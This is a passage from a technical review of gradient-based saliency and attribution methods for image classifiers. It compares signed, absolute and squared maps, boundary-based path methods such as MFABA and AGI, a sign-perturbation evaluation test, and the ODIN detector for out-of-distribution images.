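Even on MNIST, whether a derivative's sign means evidence for or against a class depends on the pixel's value. At a white pixel, a positive derivative means that the ink supports the class and a negative one means that the ink counts against the class, at least relative to black. At a black pixel, which has no ink, a positive derivative means that adding ink would raise the class score, as it might in a gap in a broken stroke. A negative derivative means that adding ink would lower the score, so the empty pixel supports the class relative to a white one. The hole in a 0 could support the class in this way, because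 filling it would make the digit look less like a 0. A signed map gives a gap in a stroke the same colour as a well-placed stroke, so a reader has to look at the map and the image together.

### Separate maps for positive and negative derivatives

Llorente and colleagues argue for keeping the gradient's signs for photographs too. Besides their positive and negative maps, they propose two maps that compare classes. The active map keeps a pixel's derivative for the predicted class only if it is larger than the derivative for every other class, and the inactive map keeps it only if it is smaller than all the others. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.5 for the predicted class, 0.9 for a second class and −0.2 for a third, the positive map shows 0.5 but the active map shows 0, because brightening the pixel would raise the second class's score more.

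To test these maps, they deleted pixels in order of importance and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. They turned deleted pixels black for the positive and active maps and white for the negative and inactive maps, because each change should lower the predicted class's score. They compared each map with the usual absolute map on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a lower number means deletion changed more predictions.

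| Network and data | Black: absolute | Black: positive | Black: active | White: absolute | White: negative | White: inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Small CNN, Imagenette | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
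| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The maps that use signs beat the absolute map in every comparison. In black deletion, the positive map cut the area by 39% to 52% for the four networks that Llorente and colleagues trained from scratch, which were 62% to 84% accurate. It cut the area by about 25% for the two pretrained networks, which were 97% and 99% accurate.

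The linear approximation predicts an advantage of this kind. Turning a pixel black changes the score by −xᵢgᵢ, which lowers it where the derivative is positive and raises it where the derivative is negative. An absolute map ranks both kinds of pixel highly, so some of its early deletions raise the score. A fairer test of the absolute map would turn each pixel black or white according to the sign of its derivative. The result is still informative about sensitivity, because the signs helped predict the effect of changing pixels all the way to black or white, even though a derivative describes only a tiny change.

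The deletion test does not show that pixels with positive derivatives are evidence for the class. In the contrast network, the positive map of the dark digit highlights the background, and turning the background black cuts the score from 0.8 to 0.1. The negative map highlights the strokes, and turning them white also cuts the score to 0.1. The positive map therefore passes under black deletion as well as the negative map does under white deletion, although only the negative map marks the digit.

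Considering the other classes didn't help much. In the table's twelve comparisons, the active or inactive map beat the simpler positive or negative one only once, tied three times and did worse eight times. Llorente and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that it might be because they replaced pixels with pure black or white instead of slightly darker or brighter shades. The definition may also be too strict. If the scores are logits, a class's probability rises whenever its derivative exceeds the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. An active map can therefore discard a useful pixel because of another class whose probability is almost zero. In the experiments, the active and inactive maps ran out of non-zero pixels after about half the image, compared with about 80% for the positive and negative ones.

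### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Taking absolute values of a single gradient only hides its signs. In methods that average gradients over noisy copies of an image, it can also change which pixels look important. For each pixel, the mean of the squared derivatives is

mean of g² = (mean of g)² + variance of g.

A squared map therefore combines a pixel's steady effect with how much its derivative fluctuates, whereas a signed average keeps only the steady effect. The table gives results for four made-up pixels, and its last column applies a method described below.

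| Derivative across the noisy copies | Signed average | Absolute average | Squared average | Variance | Guided AbsoluteGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Always −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.6 in half, −0.6 in half | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| +2 in a tenth, 0 in the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The signed average distinguishes the first two pixels but gives the third no importance. The absolute average ranks the third pixel highest but doesn't distinguish the first two. Squaring gives the most weight to the rare large derivative.

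Sarpong and Commey identify another drawback of taking absolute values before averaging. Unlike the signed average, the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model. At the third pixel, the smoothed score is locally flat, but the absolute average is 0.60. This value still measures the network's typical sensitivity near the image, but it doesn't predict the effect of brightening the pixel.

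Papers differ on whether to average gradients before or after taking their absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages raw gradients, while the main formula for the method in Sarpong and Commey's survey averages absolute values. If a program averages first and then takes the absolute value, the map still shows the size of the smoothed model's gradient.

#### Treating fluctuation as importance

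*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) sorts earlier work by how it interprets negative gradients. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM discard them, on the view that they come from inactive units or belong to other classes. SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT treat their meaning as dependent on context. A third group of papers takes them to mean that the pixel matters to the target class. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* follows the third group and assumes that the size of a gradient indicates importance regardless of its sign.

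Huang and Liu's method adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and averages the absolute gradients. It then multiplies each pixel's average by a guide based on the variance of its signed gradients. The guide is 1 for pixels whose variance is at or above a chosen percentile, such as the 85th, and equals the variance for the rest. They reason that an important pixel's gradient will swing widely between negative and positive when the image changes.

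This is almost the opposite of averaging signs, which gives a pixel a high value if its derivative rarely changes sign. In the table, the two pixels with perfectly steady derivatives disappear from the Guided AbsoluteGrad map. Few derivatives in a deep network would be perfectly steady, but the method still favours pixels whose derivatives are unstable. It also cannot show whether those pixels count for or against the class.

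Huang and Liu report that their method outperformed seven other gradient-based methods on ImageNet photographs, skin lesions and scenes from the Places365 collection. One of their measures, RCAP, restores the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image in stages. At each stage, it multiplies the class probability by the restored pixels' share of the map's total value. This is meant to favor maps with little visual noise, but two maps with identical rankings can also get different scores. In the running example, the first pixel has 60% of the total in the absolute map and 79% in the squared one, so squaring alone would raise the score. Huang and Liu also report better results on existing measures. Since the method combines absolute values with a variance guide, its overall success is weak evidence about what negative gradients mean.

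#### A sign that depends on the scale

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a mathematical argument against relying on signs. It describes the network's output as a sum of waves that rise and fall as a pixel's brightness changes. Taking the gradient amplifies the fast waves, because the derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), while averaging the gradient over perturbed images suppresses them. The averaged gradient therefore depends on the perturbation scale, which is how far the perturbed images extend from the original.

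They prove that in integrated gradients this scale can affect the sign. For example, suppose a one-pixel image has the score 4x(1 − x), where x is the pixel's value, so the score is highest at mid-grey. At x = 0.8, the derivative is −2.4. The average derivative is −0.8 over the half of the line to black that is nearest the image, 0 over the nearest three quarters, and +0.8 over the whole line.

Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a gradient's sign does not necessarily match the sign of the contribution. They prefer squared gradients, which can't cancel when added across scales and don't pass through zero merely because the sign changes. In the example, however, changing the scale changes the baseline, and each sign is correct for its own baseline. The average over the whole line compares the pixel with black, where the score is 0 instead of 0.64, so the pixel counts for the class. The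 average over the nearest half compares it with a grey of 0.4, where the score is 0.96, so the pixel counts against the class.

Their objection to signed averages over symmetric noise is harder to answer. Suppose a pixel has the best possible value v for the class, and the score falls equally on either side, as in 1 − (x − v)². The derivatives at slightly darker and slightly brighter values have opposite signs and average to zero, so a signed SmoothGrad map leaves the pixel blank even though any change to it would lower the score. Averaging absolute or squared derivatives would make the pixel visible, but it would give the same result for a pixel at the worst possible value, where the score is 1 + (x − v)², so these averages can show that a pixel matters but not whether its current value raises or lowers the score.

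Squared maps also depend on the amount of noise, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that changing it can make squared SmoothGrad explanations contradict each other. In their formula, noise also damps fast waves in the squared average, but this doesn't seem to hold in general. For a score of A·sin(ωx), the squared derivative is A²ω²·cos²(ωx), and its average over noise much wider than one wavelength is A²ω²/2, however fast the wave is. Fast waves cancel only if the derivatives are averaged before they are squared. If the noise in saliency maps comes from meaningless rapid fluctuations, as Smilkov and colleagues conjectured, squared averages will keep more of it than signed ones.

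### The sign of the input in the SIGN method

*SIGNed explanations* (Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues, 2023) proposed SIGN, short for "Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations". The basic version multiplies the gradient by the sign of the input, not the sign of the gradient, according to SignXAI's *Explanation Methods List*, the documentation of the accompanying software. Multiplying the gradient by its own sign would produce a map of absolute values.

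The calculation has four steps:

1. Remove the final softmax, so that the output is a logit, and compute its raw gradient with respect to the preprocessed image.
2. Replace each input value with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. A variant of the method compares the values with a threshold μ, which is 0 by default.
3. Multiply each derivative by the +1 or −1 for its input value.
4. Combine the colour channels and rescale the result to run from −1 to +1 for display.

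Some inputs are negative because the standard preprocessing for VGG16, the network used in the original experiments, subtracts the average colour of the training images. If the average brightness is 0.45, the running example's inputs become (0.05, −0.25, −0.45, 0.55), and its derivatives stay the same.

| Map | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02) |
| Gradient times input | (0.030, 0.075, −0.036, 0.011) |
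| SIGN | (0.6, 0.3, −0.08, 0.02) |

Gradient times input ranks the first pixel only third by size, although its derivative is twice as large as any other. The pixel's brightness is close to the average, so its input value is near zero and the product is small. The SIGN method is meant to remove this bias towards input values far from zero. It keeps the size of each derivative and uses the input only to determine the sign of the score, so the ranking by size is the same as in the absolute map.

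SignXAI applies the same idea to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Under LRP's basic rule, a pixel's share is proportional to its value times a weight, so pixels near zero again receive little. SignXAI changes this rule only in the input layer, where the pixel values enter the calculation.

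Whether the effect of input size is a bias depends on the question being asked. The entries of gradient times input add up to 0.08, which is the difference between the example's score and the score of an image of average brightness. By that comparison, the first pixel contributes little because it is nearly average. The SIGN entries add up to 0.84, which does not correspond to any change in the score. A SIGN map therefore combines the two ideas from the start of this section. The size of each entry measures sensitivity, and its sign gives the direction of the pixel's contribution relative to the threshold, provided the network is roughly linear between the pixel's value and the threshold.

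With a threshold of 0.5, the method handles the light and dark digits correctly. The light strokes have a derivative of +1 and an input sign of +1, and the dark strokes have −1 for both, so the product is +1 in each case. The method fails if the strokes and the background are on the same side of the threshold. For strokes of 0.6 on a background of 0.9, the derivative is −1 but the input sign is +1, so the map marks the strokes as evidence against the digit.

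According to the published code of Gumpfer and colleagues, the original experiments used two VGG16 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365 scenes. Gumpfer (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Structural Changes in Myocardium*, summarises the comparisons as showing that SIGN outperformed leading explanation methods on computer vision benchmarks. Both networks have the same architecture, and the method's developers ran the tests, so independent results on other networks would be more convincing. Preprocessing could also matter a great deal, because if a network takes pixel values from 0 to 1, no input is negative, and with the default threshold the SIGN map is the same as the ordinary signed map wherever the pixels aren't exactly black.

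Gumpfer also reports a later study of electrocardiograms, in which SIGN explanations matched diagnostic patterns in medical guidelines. The method may suit these recordings better than photographs because they rise and fall around a resting level. If preprocessing keeps that level near zero, the sign of the input separates upward from downward deflections. A photograph has no comparable resting level, and a pixel darker than average may belong to the object or to the background.

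## Sign steps used to build and test attribution maps

A fixed baseline such as black can reverse the sign of a pixel's contribution, as in the earlier example of light and dark digits. Boundary-based attribution methods instead use the network to find a baseline. They step the image in a direction that raises the loss until the predicted class changes, and at every step they multiply each pixel's gradient by its change to calculate its contribution. The map is meant to show which pixels keep the image on its original side of the decision boundary.

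The bookkeeping comes from integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defined that method on the straight line from a baseline to the image, but the same sum works on any path γ(t) between the two, with t running from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = ∫ (∂f/∂γᵢ) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt.

The credits φᵢ always add up to the difference in the output f between the two ends of the path. The route affects only how much of that difference each pixel receives. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which finds the closest adversarial example and draws a straight line to it. The methods below instead add up credits along the steps that led to the adversarial example, so their credits depend on whether those steps follow the gradient's signs or the raw gradient.

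### What one step credits

The following formulas are derived from that definition; none of the papers states them. Let g be the gradient of the loss and α the step size. A sign step changes pixel i by α·sign(gᵢ), so the pixel's credit is α·|gᵢ|. A raw-gradient step scaled to Euclidean length α changes the pixel by α·gᵢ/‖g‖₂, so its credit is α·gᵢ²/‖g‖₂.

| Step | Credit to pixel i | Total credit | Shares for g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02) |
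|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | α·∣gᵢ∣ | α·‖g‖₁ | 60%, 30%, 8%, 2% |
| Normalised raw | α·gᵢ²/‖g‖₂ | α·‖g‖₂ | 79%, 20%, 1%, 0% |

An attribution map built from sign steps still depends on the gradient's magnitude. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, but the attribution multiplies that step by the gradient itself. After one step, the sign path gives a map of the gradient's absolute values rather than its signs, and the raw path gives a map of its squared values.

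Those two maps rank the pixels identically, so any difference in insertion and deletion scores between the two kinds of step must come from something else, possibly the summing of colour channels. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 0.5, 0 and 0 for red, green and blue, and another has 0.2 for all three. Adding up the channels gives the two pixels credits proportional to 0.5 and 0.6 with sign steps, but to 0.25 and 0.12 with raw steps, so the ranking reverses.

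Later steps can also change the order of the pixels, because the two paths pass through different images. Suppose the loss rises at a constant rate of 0.6 as pixel A changes. For pixel B, the rate is 0.1 until the pixel has moved by 0.03, when a unit switches on and the rate jumps to 1.2. The class changes once the loss has risen by 0.1. Sign steps of 0.01 per pixel cross the boundary on the eighth step, with credits of 0.048 for A and 0.063 for B. Raw steps of the same straight-line length cross it on the twelfth, with credits of 0.100 for A and 0.003 for B, because B has not moved far enough to switch the unit on. Each map describes its own path correctly, and the definition doesn't determine which path is the better explanation.

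The 2024 review describes a correction called Important Direction Gradient Integration, which splits each path segment into a "noise direction" and an "important direction". If the important direction is that of the gradient, the correction keeps only the part of a sign step that points along g. That part has the same total credit as the full step, α·‖g‖₁, but divides it in proportion to gᵢ², as a raw-gradient step does. Treating the rest of the step as noise therefore means choosing to favour squared gradients, which Mehrpanah and colleagues argued for separately.

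### The direct comparison in MFABA

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, tested sign steps ("smooth") and normalised raw-gradient steps ("sharp") within one boundary-based method. The method raises the loss for at most 50 steps and stops when the class changes, typically after 3 to 10 steps.

To account for curvature, it credits each pixel with its change times the average of its derivatives at the start and end of the step. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the loss changes by 0.6δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂, a sign step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05. Using only the starting gradient would give credits of 0.06 and 0.01, totaling 0.07. The gradient at the end of the step is (0.4, −0.1), so the averages are 0.5 and 0, and the credits of 0.05 and 0 add up to the true rise. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, averaging cut the error rate that Zhu and colleagues report for their credits from 0.261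 to 0.012.

The table gives their scores for the two kinds of step. The last column is the area under a curve of the network's accuracy against how much information about the image it has received.

| Network | Step | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Accuracy curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Sign | 0.5368 | 0.0640 | 0.5389 |
| Inception-v3 | Normalised raw | 0.5407 | 0.0627 | 0.5367 |
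| ResNet-50 | Sign | 0.3211 | 0.0574 | 0.4854 |
| ResNet-50 | Normalised raw | 0.3237 | 0.0566 | 0.4857 |
| VGG16 | Sign | 0.2808 | 0.0424 | 0.4540 |
| VGG16 | Normalised raw | 0.2856 | 0.0410 | 0.4540 |

Raw steps did slightly better than sign steps on insertion and deletion for all three networks. The insertion gaps were 0.0039, 0.0026 and 0.0048, less than 2% of the scores. On the accuracy curve, sign steps did better on Inception-v3, raw steps did better on ResNet-50, and the two tied on VGG16. The one-step derivation predicts a near tie, particularly for paths of only a few steps.

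The paper gives no error bars for these scores. The agreement across networks is weak evidence of a real advantage, because if the two kinds of step were equally good, one of them would still win on all three networks a quarter of the time. The deletion results add little because they test the same maps. On ResNet-50, Adversarial Gradient Integration (described below) beat the better version of MFABA by 0.0458 on insertion, about 18 times the gap between signs and raw gradients.

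The step lengths may not have been comparable either. Zhu and colleagues give a single learning rate of 0.01. If it multiplies both kinds of step, a sign step on a 224 by 224 colour image has a Euclidean length of 3.9, while a normalised raw step has a length of 0.01. The sign path would then cross the boundary in far fewer steps than the raw path, and the scores would reflect step length as well as direction.

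Scores for the same method also vary a great deal between papers. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, retested MFABA on 1,000 ImageNet images. The insertion scores on the three networks were 0.3961, 0.2576 and 0.2145, which are 0.06 to 0.14 lower than the original ones. A sign-based score from one paper and a raw-gradient score from another therefore aren't reliably comparable. The small advantage of raw steps may still be real, because a comparison on the same images can be reliable even when the overall level shifts.

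### Paths that follow one gradient and credit another

Sign steps and raw-gradient steps are guaranteed to rank pixels identically after one step only if the same gradient determines both the movement and the credit. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) presents a method, AGI, that moves the image along the gradient of a chosen wrong class's probability but takes the credit from the gradient of the true class's probability. AGI repeats this for a random sample of wrong classes and adds up the maps.

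Suppose the running example g is the true class's gradient, and a wrong class has the gradient (−0.1, 0.4, −0.05, −0.02). Moving towards the wrong class by sign steps lowers the true class's probability at rates of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 for the four pixels, so the first pixel ranks highest. With raw steps the credits are proportional to 0.06, 0.12, 0.004 and 0.0004, so the second pixel ranks highest. The rankings differ because the sign version uses only the sign of the wrong class's gradient at each pixel, while the raw version also uses its size. With two classes the gradients are exact opposites, and the rankings agree again.

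Pan and colleagues use normalised raw gradients in their formulas, but their published algorithm takes sign steps with ε = 0.05. They explain that ascent on the raw gradient can get stuck at a local maximum, and that using signs, as PGD does, makes it easier to get past the decision boundary. The algorithm also divides the gradient by its length before taking the sign, which does not change the signs.

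Pan and colleagues argue that the steepest path is the right one because it corresponds to a straight line, and so the shortest route, in the features of the network's second-to-last layer. This argument doesn't cover the sign substitution, because a sign path is steepest only under a per-pixel limit. The argument has a gap even for raw gradients. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and w is the desired direction in feature space, the input gradient is Jᵀw. A small step along it moves the features along JJᵀw, which generally points in a different direction from w. The credits still add up correctly, because they do so for any path followed in small enough steps.

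Pan and colleagues did not report scores for a version with raw steps, so we can't tell from their results what the signs contributed. On Inception v3, increasing the number of wrong classes from one to 20 raised the insertion score from 0.408 to 0.561. A plain saliency map scored 0.537 on insertion but had a better deletion score, 0.036 against 0.048.

Zhuo and Ge (2024) also multiply two gradients in *IG²*. They pick a reference image from another class and move the original so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. The credit is the class output's gradient times this movement. Their algorithm divides the movement's gradient by its ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. As written, both options change only the step's length and keep the raw gradient's direction. Yet Zhuo and Ge trace the ℓ1 option to sparse attacks and describe it as selecting the features with the largest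 gradients. Such a selection resembles the best step under an ℓ1 limit and is nearly the opposite of a sign step.

Their experiments do show that the path can matter. They classified defect patterns on semiconductor wafer maps and compared three paths to the same endpoint. On a test that adds pixels in order of importance, the straight line scored 0.842, the path of an earlier method (Guided IG) 0.819 and their gradient path 0.898. The gradient path's lead of 0.056 over the straight line is more than ten times any of the insertion gaps between signs and raw gradients in MFABA, although the data and the test differ. Whether the path follows the gradient may therefore matter more than whether each step uses the gradient's magnitudes or only its signs.

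AttEXplore, another method of this family, also alters the frequency content of the image to find boundaries that are less specific to one network. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe each of its steps as α·sign(g) and the credit as the gradient times the change. Their extension keeps both formulas but computes the gradient in other ways, most of them designed to mislead a second network. On Inception-v3, the insertion score rose from 0.4056 with the ordinary repeated sign step to 0.5335 when a running average of integrated gradients replaced the loss gradient. Scores varied little across random seeds.

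That gain of 0.128 is about 33 times the gap between signs and raw gradients in MFABA on the same type of network. The choice of gradient seems to matter far more than whether to take its sign. But the experiment doesn't settle whether taking the sign helps, because no two of its variants are described as differing only in that step.

A more basic concern with all these methods is that tiny changes to an image can change an undefended network's answer, so the boundary that the path reaches may have little to do with what makes the object recognisable. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues caution that AGI may focus too much on sensitivity to small perturbations, and *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) argues that AGI's path may cross many boundaries irrelevant to the explanation. Sign steps could make this worse by changing thousands of pixels with weak gradients, but those pixels receive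 little attribution unless their gradients grow along the path.

### A sign perturbation as the test of a map

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, use the sign step to evaluate maps made by other methods. They start from a fault in insertion and deletion tests. A half-blacked-out photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's probabilities may fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the deleted pixels. In their experiments, the deletion test gave random maps a slightly better average score (0.302, where lower is better) than maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used explanation method (0.310).

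Their replacement works as follows:

1. Take one sign step that changes every colour value by +1 or −1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Skip the image if this doesn't change the predicted class.
2. Undo the change at the pixels that the map ranks highest, then at the next highest, and so on.
3. Plot the probability of the original class as it recovers, and use the area under the curve as the map's score. A higher score is better.

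The step uses signs so that the change is equally small at every pixel and the result is still a valid 8-bit image. A raw-gradient step scaled by its ℓ2 norm would change some pixels much more than others and produce fractional values.

The experiments covered 14 explanation methods and two controls (a random map and an edge detector that ignores the network) on five convolutional networks and three datasets. For some of the maps, the table gives averages over the 15 combinations of network and dataset.

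| Map | Sign perturbation | Insertion into a blurred image | Insertion into a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.561 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.371 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.708 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.532 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.401 |
| Random map | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

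The new test ranked the edge detector second to last and the random map last in all 15 combinations. Insertion into a blurred image produced each of these rankings 12 times, while deletion ranked the edge detector second to last only three times and the random map last only twice. The recovery curves were also much steadier, with the probability rising or holding level at 96.7% of steps, compared with 65% to 67% for the tests that insert pixels.

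#### Whether the test favours gradient maps

The plain gradient ranks second of the 14 methods in the sign-perturbation test and last in both insertion tests. The linear approximation explains its high rank in the sign-perturbation test. Each pixel's share of the added loss is proportional to |gᵢ|, so undoing the changes in the order of the absolute map, largest derivatives first, removes the added loss fastest. In the running example, this order removes a cumulative 60%, 90%, 98% and 100% of the added loss, while the reverse order removes 2%, 10%, 40% and 100%. If the loss were locally linear, no map could beat its absolute gradient, so the test would measure agreement with the gradient.

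The rest of the ranking fits this account. SmoothGrad averages gradients at images close to the original and scores well. Integrated gradients takes many of its gradients at nearly black images and scores below several methods in the Grad-CAM family. The test therefore favours maps of local gradients rather than gradient-based maps in general.

The test's design does not fully determine the results. SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient, which could not happen if the loss were exactly linear and the plain map showed the absolute gradient of that loss. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one level moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far enough for curvature to matter. But the plain map may also have done worse because it used the gradient of a class score instead of the loss, or because of how the program combined the colour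 channels. The gap of 0.018 between the two methods is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.148 and 0.137.

Nieradzik and colleagues repeated all their experiments with PGD to check whether their choice of perturbation mattered. On a chest X-ray dataset, the share of images whose class changed rose from 95.80% to 100%, and the ranking of the maps stayed the same. This shows that the test doesn't need a stronger search, but it isn't an independent check for bias towards gradients, because PGD also uses gradient signs and, under the limit of one level, its perturbations can differ little from the original ones. The two controls, random maps and edge detectors, can't rule out the bias either, since a test of agreement with the gradient would also rank them at the bottom.

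They also argue that the perturbed images stay close to the training data, because the histogram of pixel values hardly changes. But a histogram ignores where the changes are. The network also gets nearly all of these images wrong, so they are not ordinary to the network even though they look ordinary to a person.

The test favours the gradient, which is appropriate if the map should show where the network is sensitive to small changes. But if the map should show what the prediction depends on, the test can miss a lot, because changing a pixel by one level has no effect where the output is locally flat. A map then gets no credit for ranking that pixel highly, even if a larger change to it would alter the prediction. Deletion can detect such a dependence, but it shows the network an unfamiliar image.

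As in the masking tests, the absolute values of a pure sign map don't rank the pixels, so they should score about as well as a random map here, even though a sign step creates the perturbation.

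## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a small sign step

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple baseline for detecting out-of-distribution images. It accepts an image as familiar if the probability of the predicted class is high enough. This often fails because networks can give very high probabilities to images unlike their training data. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) improved on the baseline with a method called ODIN, which works on an already trained network. ODIN takes a small sign step that raises the top probability, the opposite of what an adversarial example does.

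### How ODIN computes its score

1. Divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, so that S_i(x; T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j/T). Training uses T = 1, and a larger T brings the probabilities closer together. Let S be the largest of these softened probabilities.
2. Move every input value by ε in the direction that raises S, which gives x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ log S).
3. Run the network on x̃ and accept the image as familiar if the new S is above a threshold. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass.

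The step doesn't need the true label because it uses the class the network already predicts. If the image passes, the network classifies the original version, so its accuracy on accepted images doesn't change.

By the same identity that gives a sign step's gain in loss, to first order

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε·‖∇ log S(x)‖₁.

The step changes every pixel by the same amount, but the score rises in proportion to the size of the raw gradient. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same S. The familiar one has the running example's gradient, (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02), and the unfamiliar one has (0.2, −0.1, 0.08, 0.02). Their sign maps are identical, but with ε = 0.1 the log score rises by 0.10 for the familiar image and 0.04 for the unfamiliar one, so a threshold can separate them. If the unfamiliar image had the larger gradient, the step would make detection worse.

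ODIN therefore depends on familiar images having larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues found that they usually did in a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, though not for every unfamiliar dataset. The difference remained between images with the same S, which suggests that the gradient's size provides information that S alone does not.

### What the temperature does

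When T is large, the softened probability has a simple approximation:

log S ≈ −log N + m/T,

where N is the number of classes and m is the top logit minus the average of all the logits. Ranking images by S is then the same as ranking them by m. At T = 1, the result depends much more on the top logit's closest rivals.

Suppose a network has four classes. On a photograph of a dog, the top logit leads the others by 1, 6 and 8, because dogs look like cats but not like cars or trucks. On an unfamiliar image, it leads all three by 4. At T = 1, the top probability is 0.73 for the dog and 0.95 for the unfamiliar image, so the detector wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. At T = 1,000, the probabilities are 0.25094 and 0.25075. The dog now ranks higher because its average lead is 5, while the unfamiliar image's is 4. Liang and colleagues likewise found that the lower logits in their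 networks were more spread out on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones with a similar average lead.

The temperature also affects the step. With two classes,

∂ log p₁/∂x = (p₂/T)·(∂z₁/∂x − ∂z₂/∂x).

If two images have the same logit derivatives, the gradient at T = 1 is 20 times smaller for an image with p₂ = 0.01 than for one with p₂ = 0.2. The most confidently classified images, many of them familiar, would gain least from the step. At T = 1,000, p₂ is close to 0.5 for both images and this difference almost disappears. The remaining factor of 1/T is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

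### The original results and the choice of ε

Liang and colleagues mainly measured the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. This false-acceptance rate is 95% for random guessing and 0% for a perfect detector. The table gives their results for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet) and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN, which they cropped or shrank to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

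| Unfamiliar images | Baseline | T = 1,000, no step | T = 1,000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

For the middle column, they tuned the settings on cropped LSUN images and applied them to the other datasets. The best ε for those images was 0, so the column appears to show the effect of temperature alone. On average, temperature cut the rate from 37.1% to 10.5%, and adding the step cut it to 7.3%. In the same test on a Wide ResNet, the corresponding averages were 39.0%, 27.3% and 23.5%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise concludes that temperature generally improves separation more than the step does.

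The step still removed 35% to 54% of the DenseNet's remaining errors on four of the five datasets. On cropped LSUN images, it raised the error rate from 8.1% to 13.8%. This would be expected if those images had gradients at least as large as those of the familiar images.

Harder tests gave much weaker results. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN cut the rate on the five photographic datasets from 68–85% to 17–50%. When the same network had to reject CIFAR-10 images, which are much more like its training data, the rate fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

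Liang and colleagues chose ε by trying 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.004, along with ten temperatures, on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the usual choice of 0.0014 is about a third of one level in an 8-bit image and about 1/22 of the 8/255 limit commonly used in attacks. Very large steps made detection worse, probably because the linear approximation no longer held.

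This procedure requires examples of the unfamiliar images that the detector will receive. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that it also produces a different ε for each test dataset, and proposes a way to choose ε without unfamiliar images. Liang and colleagues defend the procedure by arguing that settings tuned on one dataset usually work on another. The table supports this for shrunk images, but the best setting for cropped LSUN images roughly doubles the error on shrunk ones.

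### Replacing the sign with the raw gradient

Liang and colleagues took the sign step from Goodfellow and colleagues' work on adversarial examples, and their experiments don't include a raw-gradient version. The linear approximation predicts what that version would measure. All three steps in the table start from the same image, and both ε and the constant η in the last row are 0.1.

| Step | First-order rise in log S | For g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02) | For g = (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
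|---|---|---|---|
| ε·sign(g) | ε·‖g‖₁ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
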